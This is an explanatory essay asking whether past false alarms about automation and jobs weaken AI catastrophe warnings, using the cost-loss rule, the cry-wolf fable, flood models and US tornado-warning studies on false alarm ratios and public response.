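# Do past false alarms about automation weaken the credibility of AI risk warnings?

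## Warnings, false alarms and the present dispute about AI

Critics of warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that people have predicted for two centuries that machines would ruin them, and the ruin never came, so the latest warnings deserve little belief. Whether this argument works matters because nobody has yet seen the harm that the gravest AI warnings describe, so those warnings depend for now on arguments and on the credibility of the people who make them.

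In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for the magazine Fortune, Stephen Messer (2026), who co-founded an AI company, divides the warnings into two waves. He says that between about 2013 and 2023, prominent people in AI forecast the end of trucking, radiology, translation and much else, and proposed a universal basic income in response. He argues that the jobs stayed, citing a US unemployment rate of 4.3 to 4.5 per cent through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. In late 2023, he says, the warnings shifted to superintelligence and human extinction. He describes the shift as "Same people. Different story," and doesn't believe either set of warnings.

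Other critics make only half of the argument. Thomas Beck, a former human resources executive, writes only about jobs in a column for The Washington Times (2026). He compares recent forecasts of mass unemployment with those of the 1930s and 1960s and judges that history refutes them, though he allows that this time may be different. John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), leaves out jobs and recalls the statesmen and scholars who declared that the next great war would end civilisation.

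Opponents of AI also use the reply. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the anti-AI campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses technology companies of using frightening predictions as advertising. Jones writes of lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, "None of that has come to pass."

### Two kinds of warning

Messer and Jones link two kinds of prediction that differ in almost every respect. An *automation warning* is a prediction that machines or software will destroy jobs on a large scale. An *AI catastrophe warning* is a claim that advanced AI may cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

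Warnings about automation and AI differ first in the harm they predict. Mass unemployment would build up over months or years and show in official statistics, and a government could respond while it was happening. After extinction, nobody would be left to respond or to record that the warning had been right.

The mechanisms have little in common either. The economist John Maynard Keynes, whom Beck quotes, feared that employers would learn to save labour faster than the economy found new uses for it. Beck thinks such fears have failed because machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and the new spending creates jobs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of the catastrophe argument, breaks that argument into three steps: an intelligence explosion (AI systems improve AI at a growing pace), superintelligence (the result far exceeds human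 ability) and lethal misalignment (it pursues aims that human beings do not survive). Consumer spending plays no part in these steps, so Beck's account of why the power loom left plenty of work to do gives no reason to doubt them, even if it is entirely correct.

The people who warn about automation and those who warn about AI catastrophe overlap, but less than Messer suggests. Automation warnings have come from politicians, economists, activists and employers. Beck's recent examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, Ford's chief executive Jim Farley, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has warned of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment within five years. Many of the best-known catastrophe warnings come from AI researchers. McGreevy (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, put the chance that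 AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon. Coxon's own warning spread unusually far at a time when, according to Fortune (2026), public anxiety about AI had reached a record high.

Some people belong to both groups. Sam Altman of OpenAI funded a study of basic income and signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But Messer's claim that the catastrophe story replaced the automation story once the automation story had stopped working does not fit the record. El Louadi traces the catastrophe argument to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. It developed alongside the automation warnings, decades before 2023.

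### Four outcomes of a decision to warn

Anyone in a position to warn has to choose before the facts are in. The choice can turn out in four ways.

| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning given** | Missed event | Correct silence |

A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that does not occur. A *missed event* is a harmful event that nobody warned of. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, a guide to checking flood forecasts, uses the same categories and notes that a perfect system would produce neither, which no real system achieves.

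The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a weather office issues 100 tornado warnings in a year and a tornado follows 29 of them. The other 71 are false alarms, so the ratio is 71 per cent. This office would just meet the US National Weather Service's target, which is a ratio of 71 per cent or less, according to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*.

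The ratio counts only warnings, so it does not measure missed events. Forecasters measure those with the probability of detection, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the number of events that occurred. If 11 more tornadoes struck the same area without warning, the office detected 29 out of 40, or 72.5 per cent.

Both figures depend on the *warning threshold*, the probability of harm at which a warner issues a warning. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed events. US forecasters seem to have raised theirs after the tornadoes of spring 2011, one of which struck Joplin, Missouri. The false alarm ratio then fell slightly, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning, and people had less time to take cover. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause of these changes, but they cite research that points to an effort to cut false alarms.

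Tornado warnings are easier to score than AI warnings because they cannot change a tornado's path. A warning about AI can prevent the harm it predicts by changing what companies build and what governments permit. A warning that succeeds in this way is counted in the table as a false alarm, just like a mistaken one.

### Five meanings of "it did not happen"

When critics observe that a predicted disaster did not happen, any of five things may have occurred.

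1. The warning was wrong. Some people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and there was never any such danger.
2. The warning was early. The event came, or may still come, after the date the warner gave.
3. The warning was partly right. Beck himself grants that industrial machinery displaced some skilled textile workers, although their industry employed more people within decades.
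4. The warner gave the harm a low probability, and it did not come up. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent expects a dry day.
5. People acted on the warning in time. Programmers spent years correcting two-digit dates in software before January 2000, and most systems then ran normally.

An *apparent non-event* is a warning followed by no visible harm, whether because the warner was wrong, early or lucky or because people acted. *Averted harm* is harm that would have occurred if nobody had acted on the warning. It is often very hard to tell whether an apparent non-event was averted harm, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mueller's essay runs into this difficulty with the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war. Mueller gives two explanations of why the war never came. One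 is that the international system proved stable, which would make Morgenthau wrong. The other, taken from a newspaper editorial, is that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If restraint prevented the war, the people who raised the alarm may deserve part of the credit, though Morgenthau was still mistaken in thinking that nothing could be done.

An *AI timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, can be wrong about the date but right about the event. An *expired forecast* is one whose date has passed without the predicted event. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, labels its entries only as open or falsified. Its falsified entries include a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The date was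 badly wrong, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997. Anyone who had concluded from the missed date that computers would never play championship chess would also have been wrong.

Critics who compile long lists of false alarms tend to treat these cases alike. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His list includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. The pundit had the number wrong, but a pandemic did come, and a government that had prepared for one in 2019 would not have regretted it.

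Warnings that state low probabilities are harder to judge. Mueller complains that if humanity survives the decade in question, people who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction can announce that they were "90 percent right". He has a point, because a single such warning is almost impossible to refute. Suppose a warner puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent. They then give a safe decade probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 respectively, so a safe decade favours the sceptic by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

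A long record is better evidence of a forecaster's reliability than a single forecast. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of x per cent happen about x per cent of the time. A calibrated forecaster who issues thirty unrelated warnings, each at 10 per cent, should see about three come true, and the chance of seeing none is about 4 per cent (0.9³⁰). Nobody can build up such a record from forecasts of extinction, so someone who warns of extinction and wants a record has to build it on smaller questions.

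Only people who stated a low probability can use this defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If somebody builds a superintelligence and most people live, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot defend their warning by saying they gave disaster a low probability.

Many warnings of AI catastrophe fit none of the five headings because the periods they cover have not ended. Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. Jones is right that loss of control has not happened, but that does not make a warning a false alarm while its period is still open.

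### Lost trust, tired audiences and the boy in the fable

The *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms. *Alert fatigue* is a fall in response caused by the number or length of warnings, whether or not they were false. A nurse whose monitors sound hundreds of accurate alarms in a shift may start to miss some of them without doubting any. Greater accuracy should help against the cry-wolf effect, but this nurse needs fewer alarms.

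False alarms can also harm people by causing stress. In Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren went off falsely eight times in four years. The first time, a crew working on the system triggered it by accident, and it sounded for more than 40 minutes. Nautilus describes residents left with lasting stress and anxiety, but people who are anxious about the siren may still believe it.

The cry-wolf effect is named after Aesop's fable, which fits most modern disputes poorly. The boy knew there was no wolf, and the villagers learned from his first alarms that he was willing to deceive them. Their later disbelief was sensible, even though they lost the sheep. A tornado forecaster whose warning proves false has deceived nobody, and most of the people whose warnings are in dispute appear to have meant them. A sincere false alarm may still reflect poor judgement or a low threshold for raising the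 alarm, but it is not evidence of dishonesty. Messer and Jones question the motives of people who warn about AI. That accusation needs its own evidence, because a failed prediction is equally compatible with an honest mistake.

### Whether belief falls, and whether it should

The phrase "crying wolf" still conflates two questions. One is the psychological question of whether false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. Jones claims that they do, and that after hearing so many exaggerated predictions the public no longer knows what to believe, but offers no measurements. Surveys, experiments and records of how people behave after false alarms could settle this question.

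The other question is whether false alarms should lower belief in later warnings. Messer and Beck say they should, and a survey could not show whether they are right. The answer depends on how far a failed prediction is evidence about the next one, and so on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Messer uses earlier technologies such as the car, the printing press and electric light. Mueller uses mainly predictions of war, and Lewis adds famine, overpopulation and peak oil. They reach much the same verdict on AI from largely different cases, which may mean that the verdict is robust, or that each writer picked cases to suit it.

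An audience's trust in a forecaster may not match the forecaster's reliability. People may stop believing a well-calibrated forecaster after a run of bad luck, or keep believing one who has never been right. To judge whether their trust is warranted, one needs to know how many false alarms an honest and competent forecaster would produce anyway.

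## How many false alarms a sound warning policy produces

An honest, competent forecaster can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. The ratio depends on what is at stake. If a precaution costs little and the harm it prevents would be enormous, people should take it even when the harm is unlikely, which means they will often take it when no harm was coming. Meteorologists have analysed this trade-off since the 1920s with a simple formula called the cost-loss rule.

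### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, and that acting completely prevents a loss of L. Let p be the probability that the harm is coming. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing pays L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

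The best warning threshold is C/L. If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. If a warner sees a 40 per cent chance of harm but keeps quiet because the harm will probably not happen, the audience saves a cost of 1 but faces an expected loss of 40.

If a calibrated warner issues warnings when the probability of danger is 5 per cent, about 95 out of 100 will be false alarms. Acting on all 100 costs 100 and prevents five losses of 100 each, which leaves the audience 400 better off than ignoring them. At 1 per cent, acting on 100 warnings costs 100 and prevents one loss of 100, so the audience breaks even with 99 false alarms for every real danger.

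*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's villagers. It puts the cost of responding at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so an honest boy should have shouted whenever the chance of a wolf was above 10 per cent. Up to 90 per cent of his shouts could then have been false alarms, but the villagers gave up on him at a false alarm rate of about 67 per cent.

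Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why bodies overreact. In *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse 2018), a person hears a noise that may be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms and perfectly normal, but the 99 per cent figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. Much more worrying noises lower the overall share of false alarms. By Roulston and Smith's equations, if forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100 per cent are equally common, only 45 per cent of warnings issued at a 10 per cent threshold are false alarms. The share gets close to 90 per cent when the danger is rare and most warnings only just clear the threshold.

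In England, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, recommends urgent referral for most suspected cancers once a patient's symptoms carry a 3 per cent risk of cancer. Its experts wanted a threshold below 5 per cent so that doctors would find more cancers, and settled on 3 after weighing the cost. Of every 100 patients referred right at that threshold, 97 will not have cancer, but referring them was not a mistake.

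Applied to AI, the rule justifies false alarms only if the warners' probabilities are about right. Someone who announces a 5 per cent danger when the true figure is 0.1 per cent will also be wrong nearly every time, and an audience that acts on 100 such warnings will spend 100 on precautions to avoid an expected loss of 10. The rule also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold for acting doubles.

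The same warning can also justify some precautions but not others. A 5 per cent chance of losing 100 justifies paying up to 5 for complete protection, so a warning about AI with those odds and stakes could justify a safety test that costs 1 but not a halt to development that costs 20. If the loss is human extinction, the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is so close to zero that the rule seems to justify almost any precaution on almost any warning. The decision then depends on whether a forecaster can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and no one has a track record that could demonstrate that ability.

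### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022) rewrites the fable with an honest boy. On three days he hears something in the bushes and calls out that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. Everyone comes the first time, finds nothing and calls him an alarmist. Some come the second time. Nobody comes the third time, and a wolf eats them all. Spartz's moral is that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe and not take them as strong evidence that it won't happen.

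If the boy who cried wolf were right that the chance of a wolf was 5 per cent each day, no wolf would come on either of the first two days about 90 per cent of the time (0.95²), so the villagers would learn almost nothing about his reliability from those two days. Spartz's real-world example is that people relaxed after scares over SARS and H1N1 influenza passed, and then Covid-19 arrived. SARS is the better example because H1N1 did become a pandemic in 2009, though a milder one than many had feared.

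In the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf comes early, on the third day. If each warning had a 5 per cent chance of being right, the villagers would on average run up the hill 19 times for nothing before a wolf appeared. Those trips are worth making if a wolf would do enough damage, but it is easy to see why people would stop.

Michael Plant, replying to Spartz, distinguishes two boys whom the parable treats as one. The first says there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, and if the villagers panic, they have misunderstood him. The second shouts that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is above 5 per cent, and people have good reason to ignore him, as they would an oversensitive car alarm. The cost-loss rule determines when a warning is worth giving, but a boy who only shouts "Wolf!" does not tell his neighbours the probability they need to decide for themselves. Plant thinks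 extinction warnings do not closely resemble those of either boy. They are more like the warnings of a village full of boys who give different percentages, from negligible to near certainty, with none claiming that the wolf has already come.

If people treat every false alarm as a disgrace, someone who sees a real 5 per cent danger has a strong reason to say nothing until it looks much more likely. In the earlier example, someone who stayed silent about all 100 dangers would avoid 95 false alarms but leave the audience worse off by 400.

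US tornado forecasters seem to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings after 2011. Brooks and Correia report in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that the share of tornadoes with a warning before they touched down then fell from about two-thirds to about half. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, that share had risen from about a quarter while false alarms slowly became less common, because forecasting had improved. Better forecasting can reduce missed tornadoes and false alarms at the same time, which a higher threshold cannot do.

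### What a false alarm costs in belief

The calculation so far assumes that the audience acts on every warning. If false alarms make people less willing to act on later warnings, each one does more harm than C, and the best threshold is higher than C/L.

Roulston and Smith add the effect of false alarms on people's response to the cost-loss rule. In their simplest version, the share of people who act on a warning equals the threshold, which is the probability at which forecasters warn. One person in ten responds if forecasters warn at 10 per cent, and nine in ten respond if they warn only at 90 per cent. They chose this relation for its simplicity, and nobody had measured the real one. If precautions cost almost nothing and all forecast probabilities are equally common, warnings with a threshold of t cover a share 1 − t² of all the harm. Since a share t of people respond, the share of harm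 prevented is t(1 − t²).

| Warning threshold | Harm that has a warning | People who act | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold for issuing a warning is a probability of 1/√3, about 58 per cent. If the audience always obeyed warnings and precautions had no downside, the best policy would be to warn however low the probability.

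When Roulston and Smith wrote, the UK's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60 per cent or more. Severe weather usually does far more damage than precautions cost, so the cost-loss rule would call for a much lower threshold. Roulston and Smith offer imperfect compliance as "a possible justification" for the high one. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, restate this more strongly, saying that such thresholds make sense only if one assumes a cry-wolf effect. That claim is too strong, because forecasters may simply have disliked being wrong in public, or may have had in mind users for whom precautions are expensive. In any case, as Sawada and colleagues acknowledge, such a threshold suggests only that forecasters believe in cry-wolf effects, not that the effects are real.

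When Roulston and Smith made the model more realistic, the case for holding back became weaker for rare disasters. They set C/L at 1 per cent and made confident forecasts less common than doubtful ones. When false alarms put the audience off only slightly and forecasters could quite often predict the danger with confidence, the best threshold was about 30 per cent. Using it instead of 1 per cent cut expected costs by more than half. When the event was rare and the audience was very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold saved less than 5 per cent. Such an audience responds only to near certainty, which forecasts of rare events hardly ever reach, so someone who stays quiet to protect their credibility may never give a warning.

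Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities and let people apply their own cost-loss ratios. The Met Office moved partway towards this in 2011, when it began basing the colour of a warning on both the likely impact and the probability. According to its *How are weather warnings categorised?*, a yellow warning can mean minor disruption, or severe disruption that forecasters are not confident will happen.

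People can have good reasons to ignore a warning, although Roulston and Smith suggest that the villagers may have been less than rational. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model a fully rational authority that can order people out of a building and a fully rational employee who decides whether to go. The authority has a detector that is sometimes wrong, and the employee sees only the order. A problem arises when leaving is a greater burden for the employee than for the authority.

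Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a threat and the detector is right 80 per cent of the time. The chance rises to about 7.5 per cent after an alarming reading and falls to about 0.5 per cent after a reassuring one. The authority wants to evacuate people whenever the chance is above 0.3 per cent, which covers both readings, but the employee would leave only above 5 per cent. If the authority gave the order every time, the order would carry no information, so the employee would still put the chance at 2 per cent and stay. The two settle on a compromise in which the authority gives some needless orders and the employee obeys only some of the time.

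If the detector is instead right 95 per cent of the time, a reassuring reading leaves only a 0.1 per cent chance of a threat, so the authority no longer wants to evacuate after one. An order then means a 28 per cent chance of a threat, and the employee always leaves. Rigos and colleagues conclude that better detection is the best way to restore the credibility of orders. Making orders more expensive to issue would also restore it, but would waste money. Rigos and colleagues have not tested the model on real evacuations. Its logic applies wherever the person who warns does not pay for the precaution, and a campaigner who calls for a pause in AI development would usually pay less for it than the companies that had to stop.

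### How trust runs down

The evacuation game has no history, so it cannot show trust declining over time. Sawada and colleagues model that decline for floods. They simulate a thousand years of river levels, with a forecasting system that issues a warning when the probability of a flood passes a set threshold. How well the community responds depends on its preparedness, which is a weighted sum of two quantities that each run from 0 to 1:

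preparedness = γ × memory + (1 − γ) × trust.

Memory rises after a damaging flood and then halves every 25 years. Trust rises by a fixed step after a correct warning and falls by a fixed step after a false alarm or a missed flood. It stays the same when no flood is predicted and none comes. In the main version, γ is 0.5, so memory and trust count equally, and each step is 0.1. When a warning precedes a flood, full preparedness cuts the damage by 80 per cent and half preparedness cuts it by about 55 per cent.

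In one run of the flood model built by Sawada and colleagues, repeated false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. A severe flood in year 452 was forecast correctly, but it did more damage than in a version of the model in which preparedness depended on memory alone. Sawada and colleagues say that false alarms carry an "implicit cost". Even when precautions were free in the model, forecasters did best by not issuing warnings when the probability of a flood was very low.

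In the simulation, trust matters more in communities behind high levees, where floods are rare, than in communities that flood often, because people forget the last flood and forecasters get few chances to win back trust with a correct warning. As forecasts become more accurate, the success of the warning system depends more on how trust changes. Poor forecasts are useful only within a narrow range of warning thresholds, but accurate ones let forecasters adjust the threshold to suit the public.

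Both findings come from a simulation with assumed parameters. Sawada and colleagues had no data on the relative weight of memory and trust, so they weighted the two equally. They also say the evidence does not fully support their trust equation. Field studies have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce trust at all.

Simple arithmetic shows how an honest warner could run out of credibility. Suppose, for illustration, that trust starts at 0.8, falls by 0.05 with each false alarm and rises by 0.10 with each correct warning. Sixteen false alarms in a row would reduce it to zero (16 × 0.05 = 0.8). Trust holds steady only if a third of warnings come true, because each gain of 0.10 then offsets two losses of 0.05.

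A calibrated warner who speaks at 5 per cent would fall far short of that. The chance that all of the first 16 warnings are false alarms is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent. Even with average luck, trust would run out after about 19 warnings. To keep trust steady, each correct warning would have to restore 19 times as much as a false alarm destroys. People may well react that strongly to a warning that saves their lives, in which case the problem would largely disappear. But if they react as in the illustration, they will stop heeding the warnings, even though the policy is the best one for people who do heed them.

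### Warnings that no survivor could confirm

This problem is worst for warnings of extinction. A flood forecaster can regain lost trust with the next correct warning, but nobody would survive to credit a correct warning of extinction. An extinction warning can therefore only lower trust if its date passes, or leave trust unchanged until then. A warner who never gives a date avoids losing trust but cannot gain any. In a model like that of Sawada and colleagues, preparedness would depend on trust alone, because no community remembers an extinction. Warnings of lesser AI catastrophes could in principle be confirmed, though only through terrible harm.

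People who warn of extinction have to earn trust by predicting smaller things, such as how AI systems will score on a given test by a given date or what kinds of misbehaviour researchers will observe. A good record would show that they understand the technology and state probabilities honestly.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions may reveal little about their views on extinction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scored the early results of a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk.

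Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Even the lower forecast would have given anyone with a warning threshold of 1 per cent enough reason to prepare. The next set of questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to test whether accuracy over five to eight years is any better guide to who is right about extinction.

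## What repeated false alarms do to public response

Sawada and colleagues assume in their flood model that false alarms reduce trust, but the field evidence is mixed. Most of it comes from the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers who studied the same kind of warning have reached opposite conclusions. The most detailed record of how people respond to alarms comes from Ukraine, where people responded less and less to air-raid alerts, apparently for reasons other than false alarms.

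Research on the question began in the laboratory. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) reported a long series of experiments in which volunteers waited for a shock. Three warnings, A, B and C, preceded it, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz used this finding to design a further experiment, under time pressure, to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour.

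Outside the laboratory, too, people can fear an alarm without acting on it immediately. In Carnation, Washington, the town with the faulty siren, a resident named Becker told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would probably feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. Because of the false alarms, she would lose time that she might need in a real emergency.

Breznitz also varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false. Unlike his volunteers, people who hear a tornado siren can check the warning by looking out of a window, asking neighbours or watching television, and they have years of experience with local storms.

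### Tornado studies that found an effect

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for the effect in records of deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared places with different local false alarm ratios, allowing for other influences on casualties such as the strength of the tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injured between 14 and 32 per cent more. The ranges cover the different definitions they used for the local area and for the period over which to count false alarms.

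The national false alarm ratio fell over those years, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that this cut deaths by 4 to 11 per cent. They found that longer advance notice saved about as many people as a lower false alarm ratio did. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by raising or lowering their warning threshold. Issuing more warnings would catch more tornadoes, but people would take each warning less seriously, and the two effects would roughly cancel.

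This evidence is indirect because casualty records do not show who took shelter. Some places may also have features, such as hills and trees that hide an approaching funnel, that make tornadoes both harder to forecast and more deadly. Leaving such a feature out of a statistical model would make false alarms appear responsible for deaths they did not cause.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed residents of one large US region and matched their answers to the National Weather Service's archive of warnings and tornadoes. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Respondents' opinions of the system's accuracy depended partly on its real record where they lived and partly on their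 knowledge and background.

Ripberger and colleagues found every step that the cry-wolf effect requires: errors reduced trust, and lower trust weakened people's response to warnings. However, the study measured response only by what people said they would do, and people often overestimate how sensibly they would behave in an emergency. Missed tornadoes damaged trust as well as false alarms, so the result gives forecasters little reason to think that staying quiet would protect trust.

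For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households in counties affected by 17 severe weather events around the United States between 2008 and 2010. They called within about a month of each event and asked people what they had done. They compared the answers from 804 interviews with each county's false alarm ratio over about three years.

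People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 2 per cent, so ten points lowered them by about 18 per cent. The effect on taking shelter was larger. If 100 people took shelter for every 100 who did nothing in one county, the model predicts about 61 for every 100 in an otherwise similar county with a ratio ten points higher.

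Trainor and colleagues called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and protective behaviour, but urged caution. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach gave an interview, and women, white people and those over 65 were overrepresented.

A more serious weakness is that the false alarm ratio varied only between the 17 places, so for this purpose the sample is much smaller than 804. Those places had very different storms. Riley County, Kansas, had a tornado rated 4 on a 0-to-5 damage scale, Denver had a false alarm, and the Bronx had a weak tornado that forecasters had missed. The statistical model did not include the storm's strength. If weaker storms happened to strike the counties with more false alarms, people there had less reason to take shelter, whatever they thought of the warnings.

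Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates at a large university in Nebraska. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, who published a survey of their own two years later, report that the students who thought false tornado alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. Other beliefs also kept students from taking shelter. Many believed local folklore that tornadoes threatened the city less than the surrounding countryside, and students who believe that may ignore warnings even from a system with a perfect record.

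### A large survey that found no effect

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 residents of twelve south-eastern US states. Most US tornado deaths occur in that region, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. Like Trainor and colleagues, they compared answers with the false-alarm record of each respondent's county, this time over five years.

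The respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39 per cent on average, but the actual ratio in their counties averaged 87 to 88 per cent. People in counties with more false alarms did not give higher estimates, and the correlation between estimated and actual ratios was almost zero (0.01).

The surveys also asked people whether they had acted after a tornado alert, such as by going to a safe place or collecting supplies. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted their answers. Contrary to the fable, people who perceived a higher false alarm ratio were more likely to have acted, with odds about 0.8 per cent higher for each extra percentage point in their estimate.

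That last result seems poor evidence that believing that many alerts are false makes people safer. People who rated the alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted, by about 1.6 per cent per point. Anyone who thinks most alerts are false should rate them as inaccurate, yet the two ratings were almost unrelated. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions, or some respondents may have given high numbers to every question.

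When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent agreed they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. But 44 per cent said they would be more critical of it, 38 per cent said they would second-guess it, and 55 per cent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. These figures add up to far more than 100 per cent, so many people expected both to take the next warning seriously and to check it first, much as Becker does in Carnation. When no tornado came, people mainly felt relieved and grateful, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself.

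Respondents who had ignored a warning seldom cited doubts about its accuracy. Of the reasons offered, 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 868 had judged from previous experience that they were not in danger, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert. The answers based on experience could still reflect a cry-wolf effect, since that experience may have been a series of warnings followed by no harm.

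Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are on the fence to issue the warning. Simmons and Sutter's figures would make that decision a toss-up.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

| Study | False alarms measured by | Response measured by | Result where false alarms are higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Local record | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated response to an imagined warning | Less trust and less protective action |
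| Trainor and colleagues | County record and perception | Action reported within about a month | Less action by record, no link with perception |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | Perception | Reported likelihood of seeking shelter | Less sheltering |
| Lim and colleagues | County record and perception | Remembered action | No link with record, more action by perception |

Small samples alone do not explain the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues' central estimate is that ten extra points on the county ratio cut the odds of acting by 18 per cent. In one pair of Lim and colleagues' surveys, the margin of error runs from a 3 per cent cut to a 15 per cent rise, and in the other pair from a 6 per cent cut to a 13 per cent rise. Taken at face value, these results are consistent with a small cry-wolf effect in the South-East, but not with one of 18 per cent. The true margins are probably wider,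 because people in the same county share one ratio, so their responses are not independent evidence of its effect.

Part of the explanation is that people do not know how often warnings are false. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, and 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. The Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, so a family that waits out the storm may never learn whether a tornado touched down on the far side of the county.

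The county record is also a crude measure of what any one resident has experienced. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any of the warnings. Few residents could tell a county where one tornado followed 13 warnings from a county where none did, yet the false alarm ratio would be 92 per cent in the first and 100 per cent in the second.

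People also mean different things by a false alarm. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated time. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define the term, about 41 per cent described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, because a spotter had made a mistake or, in some answers, because somebody had lied. Seven per cent thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2 per cent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. People may also count a warning as correct because a violent thunderstorm shook their house, even if no tornado formed, or as false because they saw nothing, even if a tornado struck five miles away.

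People's trust in the forecaster may also affect how many false alarms they think there have been. Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in their local weather providers believed false alarms were less common, while the county's actual false alarm record made no significant difference to what people believed. The survey cannot show whether trust came first, because noticing many false alarms may also reduce trust. If trust comes first, forecasters could improve their record by several points without the people who distrust them noticing.

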